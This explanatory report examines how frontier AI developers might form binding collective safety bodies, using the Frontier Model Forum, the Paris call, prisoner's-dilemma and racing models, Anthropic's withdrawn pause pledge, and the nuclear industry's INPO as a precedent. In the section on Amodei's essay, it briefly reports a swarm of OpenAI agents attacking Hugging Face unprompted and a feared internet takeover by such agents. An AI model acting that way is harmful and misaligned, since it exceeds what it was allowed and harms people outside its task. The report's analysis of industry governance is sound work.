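# When AI developers form binding collective safety bodies: conditions, enforcement and stability

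## What makes a collective safety body binding

A collective safety body is an organisation through which competing companies set safety rules for their own industry. Stockbrokers have had such bodies for decades. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have experimented with them since 2023. Their efforts range from a private channel for exchanging warnings to plans for a full standards authority. These arrangements differ greatly in what they can make a member do, and readers can learn little about that from the word "commitment" in a press release.

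A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability then available, so any list of such companies quickly becomes outdated. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, says in *Our mission* that it counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. It chose this fairly generous definition to include more firms. Legislators have instead set fixed thresholds. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gives these as 10^25 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps that go into training a model) in European Union law and 10^26 in California and New York, so a model between the two thresholds counts as frontier under EU law but not in either state.

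In June 2026 the association had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company DeepSeek also build advanced models but were not members.

### What such a body would decide

Testing before release is the most familiar subject for a collective rule. Developers already run what the Frontier Model Forum calls frontier capability assessments, which check whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and whether it could act autonomously in dangerous ways. A collective rule would specify which tests every developer must run and which results should delay a release.

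Incident reporting differs from voluntary information sharing, though people often confuse the two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes incident reporting as typically one-way, from a company to an authority, within a fixed period after something has gone wrong. Information sharing can happen at any time and in any direction, and a company can decline to do it.

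Security rules would cover model theft and subtler leaks such as adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. Meserole (2026) warned a US congressional committee, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, that this copies the stronger model's capabilities but not its safeguards. One developer's careless access controls can therefore undo another developer's precautions.

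The last subject is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It became a serious part of the industry's public debate when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of it on 12 September 2026. A pacing rule is probably the hardest of the four to keep without some means of compulsion, because it restricts what the company sells, whereas a testing rule might delay a developer by a few weeks.

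### Three questions

All four subjects invite free riding, which means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without bearing its cost. If five developers each spend two months testing a model and a sixth skips the tests, the sixth shares in whatever public trust the others have earned and gets to market first. A binding safety body exists to prevent this. It is an organisation of competing firms that sets safety rules, checks compliance and can impose a cost on a member that breaks them. Three questions show whether a given organisation fits the description:

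1. Can the body make a rule against a member's wish?
2. Can it discover a breach?
3. Can it impose a cost that the member cannot escape by resigning?

A body that needs every member's consent for each rule will tend to adopt only what its most reluctant member will accept, which is often what all the members already do. Majority voting or an independent board removes each member's veto.

Discovery matters because much of what a safety rule would govern happens inside the company. Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model, but they cannot see which tests it ran or what it did with a bad result unless someone has a right to inspect the company.

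The question about resignation is the easiest to overlook, but it matters because a fine can deter a member only up to what leaving would cost it. Suppose breaking a rule is worth *g* to a member, the body catches a breach with probability *p*, the fine is *F*, and leaving the body would cost the member *L*. A member will resign rather than pay a fine larger than *L*, so the expected cost of a breach is *p* × min(*F*, *L*). The rule deters only if that is at least *g*. In an invented example, skipping a test gains a developer $100 million, the body catches half of all breaches, the fine is $1 billion, and leaving costs $20 million. The expected cost of cheating is $10 million, and would stay the same if the fine were ten times as large.

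A contract can improve on this by keeping a former member liable for breaches it committed before leaving. The member can still resign first and then break the rule, so a long notice period also matters.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a similar test from political theory. Rost follows Mark Bovens in treating an agent as accountable when others can observe its conduct, a competent body can require it to justify that conduct, and that body can impose consequences. Rost also looks for an independent forum and a record of actual enforcement, which helps avoid judging a body by its statutes alone. The test doesn't consider whether the agent can leave, which is a serious gap for a private body whose members are competitors.

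### Four grades

Arrangements among competitors fall roughly into four grades.

| Grade | Rule against a member's wish | Discovery of a breach | Cost that resignation does not cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum for sharing information | No | Only what members volunteer | None |
| Public pledge | No, each signatory accepts the text | Outsiders can compare conduct with the text | Damage to reputation |
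| Contract with penalties | Yes, if the contract allows majority decisions | Yes, if the contract gives inspection rights | Penalties for past breaches, and for later ones until the notice period ends |
| Membership that the law requires | Yes, within the powers the law grants | Yes, if the body can demand records | Loss of the right to do business |

The top two rows differ less than they appear to. A pledge adds publicity, which matters somewhat to a company that sells to cautious customers and much less to other companies. A contract is much more binding because a court or an arbitrator can make a firm pay.

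When the law requires firms to belong to a safety body, a firm that resigns must also leave the business. US securities brokers that deal with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) on these terms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its industry. Some SROs have no legal membership requirement, which puts them at the contract grade. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would for now reach that grade at best because, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies intend to launch it without government oversight.

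### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. It is a non-profit association funded by its members' fees, and it has a policy against lobbying. Its three functions are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information.

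The Frontier Model Forum has done a fair amount of work on a modest budget. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative funded by the Forum's founding members and several philanthropists. One of the fund's grants supported a 322-question test of whether a model can help with practical problems in virology experiments. The Forum's *Publications* page lists some two dozen issue briefs and technical reports, on subjects from biosafety thresholds to the security of AI agents. These describe good practice, but members can ignore any they disagree with.

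The agreement on information sharing dates from March 2025, and all the members signed it. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards);
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model;
- capabilities of concern, for instance a model's skill at offensive hacking.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and the Forum has used this material to write guidance on prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. All of this sharing is voluntary. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described it to Congress as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement".

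The closest thing the Frontier Model Forum has to rules is its conditions of entry. Its *Membership* criteria require a firm to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and promise financial support for at least three years. These conditions apply when a firm joins. The criteria include no procedure for rechecking or expelling a member later, and the board that would have to make such decisions consists of the members' own representatives.

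So the Forum belongs in the lowest grade. It cannot overrule a member, it receives only the information members choose to share, and a firm that left would mainly lose access to the shared warnings. Even that loss may shrink, because the Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies. This is plainly good for safety, since a warning about a jailbreak does more good the more developers receive it, but it also gives members less reason to stay.

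Companies will probably admit a weakness more readily to an association that cannot punish them for it, which is a reasonable argument for this design. If so, giving the Forum the power to penalise members could cut off the information it now collects, and it might be wiser to put enforcement somewhere else.

### The Paris call

The Paris call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026 came out of a partly virtual meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France convened. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office. Six states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations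 and research institutes joined them.

BetaKit, a Canadian technology outlet, noted that the governments of the United States and China had not signed the call, and neither had Google or Meta. Amazon and xAI did not sign either, so only half of the Frontier Model Forum's members are signatories. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting but are not on the list. The call remains open to others.

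ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) has the fullest account of the contents. Developers of advanced models undertake to:

- tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- let qualified independent experts evaluate them;
- set up mechanisms for interrupting a system's operation;
- strengthen internal oversight.

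Developers, governments and researchers promise a common framework for evaluating risks, including the risk that people lose control of a system. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository and to improve early warnings of serious incidents. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

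The call would go well beyond the Forum, particularly on discovery, because a public repository of test results would let anyone see whose results are missing. But the framework and the repository are still promises. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or sanctions, and BetaKit also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The published accounts don't mention an outside authority that could order a company to use its interruption mechanism. The call is a public pledge, so a signatory that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps difficult conversations with six governments.

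### Company frameworks and standards committees

Two other things are often mistaken for collective rules. One is a company's own safety framework, a document describing the tests and precautions it intends to adopt as its models become more capable. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with such a framework, more than double the number at the start of that year. A framework can be stricter than anything rivals would agree to. But the company that writes it also interprets it and can rewrite it, so on its own it offers competitors no assurance.

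ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each firm to answer for its own products. That position makes sense if a developer bears most of the damage its models cause, but it looks weaker where the harm falls on strangers or on the rest of the industry.

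The other is the technical standards committee, which writes specifications, such as how to measure something or what a test report should contain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has been drafting a standard on the testing and evaluation of AI, and the Forum submitted comments in September 2025. Such a committee may well overrule an objecting company when it settles the text of a standard. But it ordinarily does not inspect or fine anyone, and a company that dislikes the standard need not adopt it. A standard gains force when a law, a customer's contract or a binding safety body makes compliance a condition of something the company wants.

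### The conditions

It is harder to explain why a developer would accept a body that can overrule it than to recognise such a body. Competition may make caution too expensive for a developer acting alone, but it also rewards any developer that breaks a common rule. Firms have more reason to police each other when one firm's accident would harm every firm in the industry. The number of developers and the strength of competitors not bound by the rules also matter. Much also depends on whether firms expect a costly law if they do nothing, whether the government could write and enforce one, whether an agency supervises the private body, and what competition law allows rivals to agree on. Even when these conditions are favourable, the body still has to detect and penalise breaches, and keep doing so after the alarm that brought its members together has faded.

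## How competition shapes the incentive to accept a common rule

Whether a developer gains by following a safety rule depends largely on what its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can be used to model this. In the example below, two firms must each decide whether to comply with a testing rule or cut corners. The numbers are invented and represent each firm's profit from one generation of models, minus its expected losses from accidents.

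| | B complies | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 10 each | A gets 3, B gets 13 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 13, B gets 3 | 6 each |

If B complies, A earns 10 by complying and 13 by cutting corners, because cutting corners gets it to market first. If B cuts corners, A earns 3 by complying and 6 by cutting corners too. Either way, A earns 3 more by cutting corners. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut corners and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 under a rule that held.

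Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can trap firms that are not reckless. A would cut corners even if it were certain that B would comply, so better information about B doesn't help. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty of more than 3 on a firm that cuts corners.

### Repeated rounds

Developers release new models several times a year, so they face this choice repeatedly, and a firm that cuts corners today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose each firm complies as long as the other always has, and cuts corners for ever after a breach. Let δ be the value a firm puts on a unit of profit in the next round, as a fraction of a unit now. Permanent compliance is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). A breach brings 13 at once and 6 in every later round, worth 13 + 6δ/(1 − δ) in total. Compliance is at least as good when

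δ ≥ (13 − 10)/(13 − 6) = 3/7, or about 0.43.

A breach gains the firm 3 once and costs it 4 in every later round, so a firm needs only moderate patience to comply.

If the lone cutter's lead is instead worth 40, perhaps because it locks in customers or because the stronger model helps to build the next one, the threshold rises to (40 − 10)/(40 − 6) = 30/34, or about 0.88. That is hard to meet, because δ also includes the chance that there will be a next round. A firm that discounts the next round's profit by 5 per cent, and sees a 10 per cent chance that the race will be over by then, has a δ of about 0.86. It would therefore cut corners, though it would comply if the lead were worth only 13.

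The true threshold may be higher than 30/34. The calculation assumes that the rival can retaliate and reduce the cutter's profit to 6. If the cutter's lead lasts and it keeps earning more than 10 whatever the rival does, it will break the rule however patient it is. The calculation also assumes that the rival notices at once. With the original prize of 13 and a rival that takes four rounds to notice, the threshold rises from 0.43 to about 0.81. And if both firms know which round will be the last, they will cut corners in it, which removes the reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the first.

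### The assurance game

The incentives in a single round change if a firm that cuts corners alone earns 9 instead of 13, perhaps because customers avoid it or it has to pay for more of the damage it causes. If B complies, A still earns 10 by complying but now earns only 9 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A still earns 3 by complying and 6 by cutting corners. Each firm now wants to do whatever the other does, so the outcome is stable whether both comply or both cut corners.

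This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. What A does depends on the probability *p* that it gives to B's compliance. Complying is better for A if

10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 9*p* + 6(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 3/4.

A firm that is 70 per cent sure its rival will comply will therefore cut corners, even though it would rather that both complied. Evidence that raises its confidence to 80 per cent is enough to make it comply without a fine, and an inspector whom both firms trust could supply that evidence. Reducing the loss from misplaced trust also helps. If the rule let a firm return to full speed as soon as its rival broke it, and the lone complier then earned 5 instead of 3, the confidence threshold for complying would fall to 1/2.

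A's promise to comply is, on its own, weak evidence that it will. Whatever A plans to do, it earns more if B complies: 10 rather than 3 if A complies, and 9 rather than 6 if A cuts corners. B therefore knows that A would promise to comply in either case.

The same two firms can be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how much they care about the future. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that repetition can give a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of a stag hunt. For example, in the original game with its prize of 13, a firm with a δ of 4/7 that cuts corners against a retaliating rival earns a discounted average of exactly 9 per round. Repetition makes compliance possible, but the firms still need enough trust to start complying.

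### The racing model

In the two-firm game, the firms can only comply or cut corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which each team chooses exactly how careful to be. The model works as follows:

- There are *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
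- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

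In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the reduction only adds to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if the figure exceeds 1.

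The formulas in the paper also cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. For two teams and μ = 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every row of the table, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Adding teams usually increases the risk.

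In this model, when every team can see every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking it. A winner with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, for example, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster.

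A safety body can still have reason to inspect developers, because the harm in this model comes from information about capability, and information about precautions helps in the assurance game. An inspector could in principle confirm that a developer had run its tests without revealing how strong the new model was. In practice the two are hard to separate, since many safety tests measure dangerous capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can hinder trust.

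The percentages deserve little weight because they depend on simplifying assumptions. The race happens once and has one winner, so no team can retaliate. Every team feels the same enmity toward the others and makes the same, correct estimate of the danger. The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators. The paper suggests some refinements, such as uncertain knowledge of capabilities and a race that unfolds gradually. It solves only for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, and mentions only briefly that an agreement could move the teams away from it. The model is therefore more useful for showing what a safety body would have to overcome than for predicting whether one will form.

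### The case for cooperation

Drug companies, like AI developers, profit from being first, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already penalize safety failures in established industries. They argue that these pressures are weaker on AI developers. Buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and even developers find it hard to measure. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and a very large accident could cost more than any company could pay. Regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, and a company that disliked one country's rules could move to another.

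Competition then weakens whatever incentive is left. As a remedy, Askell and colleagues propose cooperation, in which each company maintains an acceptable investment in responsible development but can still compete over everything else. They identify five factors that make such cooperation more likely, each of which corresponds to a quantity in the two-firm game.

| Factor | What helps | Quantity in the game |
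|---|---|---|
| High trust | Greater confidence that the rival will comply | *p* |
| Shared upside | A better result when both comply | 10 |
| Low exposure | A smaller loss from complying alone | 3 |
| Low advantage | A smaller gain from cutting corners alone | 13 |
| Shared downside | A worse result when both cut corners | 6 |

The list is useful mainly for matching measures to problems. A joint declaration works by raising trust, which can settle an assurance game but does nothing in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. A penalty reduces the advantage of defecting, as would an agreement to share the gains from winning, which Askell and colleagues mention in a note. If a lone winner had to hand over 15 of its 40, the patience needed for compliance would fall from 0.88 to 15/19, or about 0.79. In 2018, OpenAI made a related promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious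 project that came close to building human-level AI first.

Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies:

- correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks and about how far the companies' interests conflict;
- doing joint research;
- opening development to outside scrutiny;
- adding incentives for good conduct, for example early access to the newest computing hardware.

One suggestion is that rivals should open up to scrutiny in small, reciprocal steps. A firm then risks little at each step and learns how the other behaves before taking the next.

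The paper's argument depends on at least a moderate advantage from being first, though the paper acknowledges that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's work. If followers can copy a new model cheaply, a lead is worth less, and companies have less reason to cut corners to get one. The paper also acknowledges that real compliance comes in degrees, and that a company may break a vague agreement without meaning to. Most of the paper's simplifications probably make cooperation look harder than it is, since real firms meet repeatedly. But it warns that if progress becomes very rapid, the race may come to resemble a single round.

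### Anthropic's pause pledge

The developers' policies and public statements offer some evidence of the real payoffs, which nobody outside the companies can observe. The clearest example is a promise that Anthropic made and then withdrew.

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and described it at the time as a set of if-then rules. If a system showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not deploy it or train more powerful models until particular safeguards were in place. The pledge didn't depend on what rivals did, so in the game's terms, Anthropic accepted the risk of complying alone and earning 3.

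Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the introduction, the company explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME, in remarks that Semafor quoted, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company statement that Firstpost reported also cited the lack of effective regulation.

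Three conditional commitments took the place of the old pledge:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match their precautions, and delay its work if necessary.
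- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first commitment closely resembles the leader's behaviour in the racing model, where the leader uses its lead to improve safety until the lead is gone. The second is what a firm would offer in an assurance game. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, other firms' compliance would give a firm no reason to comply.

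However, the conditions are demanding. "Strong evidence" about *all* competitors is much harder to get than three-quarters confidence about one, and Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is good enough. Anthropic can also rewrite the document, and had listed three further versions by the end of May 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety pledges worthless. This reaction matters because a withdrawn pledge makes rivals less confident in the next one, and cooperation in an assurance game depends on that confidence.

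### Amodei's essay and the replies

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should adopt together the restraint his company had said it couldn't practise alone. He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

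He thought little of earlier calls for a pause because, he says, the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful systems go wrong. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that spending an extra year or two on that work could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wants government support for the second because some forms of coordination would raise legal difficulties. Passing laws takes time, so in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said that companies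 should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime. He expected this to go better once evaluators could verify what each company was doing. Putting verification before restraint is the right order for an assurance game.

The replies came quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours in which the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Their commitments varied a good deal:

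- Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added the next day that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin.
- Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right".
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed towards the right path, that details remained to be settled, and that it fitted his company's call for an industry-wide standards body, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported.
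- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, rejects industry-wide coordination.

In November, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how one company can change the others' payoffs without any agreement. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, caution attracts talent, so a company loses less than it seems to by complying alone and gains less by cutting corners. He calls this a "race to the top". The evidence is his own account of his own company's recruiting, and he admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the field. The critic thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race on capability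 as well as on safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practice is inadequate.

### Cheap statements or a problem of assurance

Self-interest could easily explain all these statements, even if no one intends to slow down. In the original game, a firm that plans to cut corners earns 13 instead of 6 if it can talk its rival into complying, so every firm has a reason to praise restraint. A firm that promises to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until they do. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's whole plan, and that the companies were still investing heavily. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share offering, and xAI had raised $20 billion to accelerate its work. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest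 Test*, listed "marketing ploy" among the common readings of the essay. The leading companies also have a less cynical self-interested reason to support a slowdown, because one that holds everyone back equally preserves their lead.

The better evidence for an assurance problem comes from actions that would hurt a firm planning to cheat. Evaluators with an employee's access are a serious danger to a company that breaks its own rules, but only a nuisance to one that follows them. Anthropic accepted such evaluators without waiting for anyone else, Altman promised the same day to match it, and by November Amodei had reported that Anthropic had begun working with them. OpenAI's pause in training that summer, which lasted a little over two weeks, was also a sacrifice. But it followed alarming behaviour by OpenAI's own agents, so it shows that OpenAI was concerned about its own systems and is weak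 evidence of how it responds to restraint by others.

The assurance reading looks fairly convincing for inspection and testing, where a developer gives up relatively little by going first and one has already matched another's offer. The evidence is much weaker for pacing. None of the September replies specified how much a company would slow down. The most informative case would be a developer that slowed its work after seeing good evidence that a rival had slowed, but neither Amodei nor those who answered him pointed to one.

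Executives with identical sales forecasts could also be in different games if they disagree about the danger. Suppose again that a lead is worth 40 and joint compliance earns 10, but that cutting corners carries a 10 per cent risk of a disaster for the company that does it. Cutting corners alone is then worse than joint compliance if the company values the loss from a disaster at more than 300. For an executive who thinks the risk is 1 per cent, the loss would have to exceed 3,000. The more cautious executive may therefore be in an assurance game while the other is in a dilemma, and Askell and colleagues warn that the more cautious company will then expect the other to cut corners. Zuckerberg's position leaves Meta's rivals with less evidence about what Meta would do under a common rule, though it doesn't imply that Meta cuts corners. Some rivals may need that evidence before they comply.

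Recursive self-improvement, Amodei's first reason for slowing down, makes an accident more damaging, which favours compliance, but it also makes a lead more valuable and brings the last round closer, which favours cutting corners on safety. If developers put off an agreement until the danger is undeniable, the gain from breaking it may have grown faster than their fear of an accident. They would therefore do better to settle the rules while a lead is still worth about 13.

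## When one firm's accident damages the whole industry

In the previous section's examples, the only developer harmed by an accident was the one that caused it, but its rivals may be harmed as well. Common fate is the condition in which one firm's accident harms every firm in the industry. The harm can spread through shared reputation, shared liability, or a legal reaction that restricts all the firms.

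An accident at one firm can damage its rivals' reputations when the public can't tell the firms apart. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a finding that when one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares lost 1 per cent. Rivals can also be made to pay for the damage. For instance, the US government could not establish which companies had filled certain toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up. A legal reaction can also stop even careful firms from operating. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of Japan, which shut nearly all its reactors for several years after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi.

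When one firm's accident harms the whole industry, each firm has reason to care about its rivals' precautions, but not necessarily to take more of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident costs the developer responsible $1 billion and each of its five rivals $300 million. A precaution costs $40 million a year and lowers a developer's yearly chance of an accident by two percentage points. A developer that adopts it alone saves an expected 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs. If all six adopt it, each saves another 5 × 0.02 × $300 million, or $30 million, because its rivals are less likely to have accidents. Each developer then saves $50 million a year at a cost of $40 million.

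Each developer would still do better by letting the other five pay. Common fate is therefore a reason to set up a binding safety body, but it doesn't remove the temptation to break the body's rules. In this example, the reason to set up the body disappears if an accident costs each rival less than $200 million. Rivals may even gain from an accident if frightened customers leave the careless developer and buy from them.

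### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979, part of the reactor core melted in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. In December 1979, two months after the commission's report, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body funded by nuclear plant operators. According to *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral from the US Navy's nuclear fleet, which had an extraordinary safety record.

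The standard history of INPO is Rees (1994), *Hostages of Each Other*. The title echoes INPO's founding chairman, who said that after the Three Mile Island accident "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The utilities had good reason to think so. Shares in electric utilities fell as a group after the accident, and Barnett and King noted in 2008 that US regulators had approved no new nuclear plant since.

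A shared reputation can also give firms a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Trout recounts that other plant owners then pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly out of court. The settlement protected the industry's reputation, but the public and perhaps other operators lost a chance to learn more.

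### Peers, grades and insurance

The fullest official description of INPO comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied it in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

An inspection team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two more on the report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how staff dealt with earlier mistakes. INPO shared useful lessons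 with the other plants without naming the plant inspected.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was expensive to run. It had about 400 employees, matched industry salaries, and had a budget of $99 million for 2010, or a little under $1 million per reactor. At that rate, the Frontier Model Forum's revenue of $3 million would cover about three reactors.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to shut the plant. About 40 per cent of sites received a 1, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At an annual conference, its president read out every site's grade to the 26 chief executives in a private room, and an executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, before a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the best plants. The oil spill commission quotes one chief executive as saying that this got the whole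 top level of the industry "focused on the poor performer".

Insurance added financial pressure to the embarrassment. Nuclear operators insure their own plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL's staff can read the INPO grades, though they may not keep copies, and NEIL charges better-rated sites less. Trout writes that a NEIL policy requires INPO membership. The commission describes a slightly looser rule, under which a utility may leave INPO if it tells NEIL promptly and shows that it has equivalent oversight. No utility had tried this, and NEIL's board would have quickly discussed cancelling the cover of any that did. The risk of losing cover makes the cost of leaving, *L* in the deterrence formula given earlier, very large.

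A separate law, the Price-Anderson Act, covers harm to the public and limits operators' liability. Under a 1975 amendment, if an accident at any plant causes more damage than the first layer of insurance covers, every operator in the country must contribute, but only after the accident. The utilities therefore shared liability for each other's accidents four years before Three Mile Island, yet they founded INPO and a mutual insurer only after it. Trout thinks a payment due only after a disaster is too remote to change behaviour, whereas a yearly premium is not. That is plausible, but the utilities began paying premiums to a mutual in the same period as the accident frightened them, so we can't separate the effect of the premiums from the effect of the fear.

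### Peach Bottom

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant and found employees asleep on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, did not order the plant to shut until March 1987. In 1988 INPO helped force out the utility's leaders. According to Trout, who relies on Rees, INPO did so by passing damaging information to the NRC.

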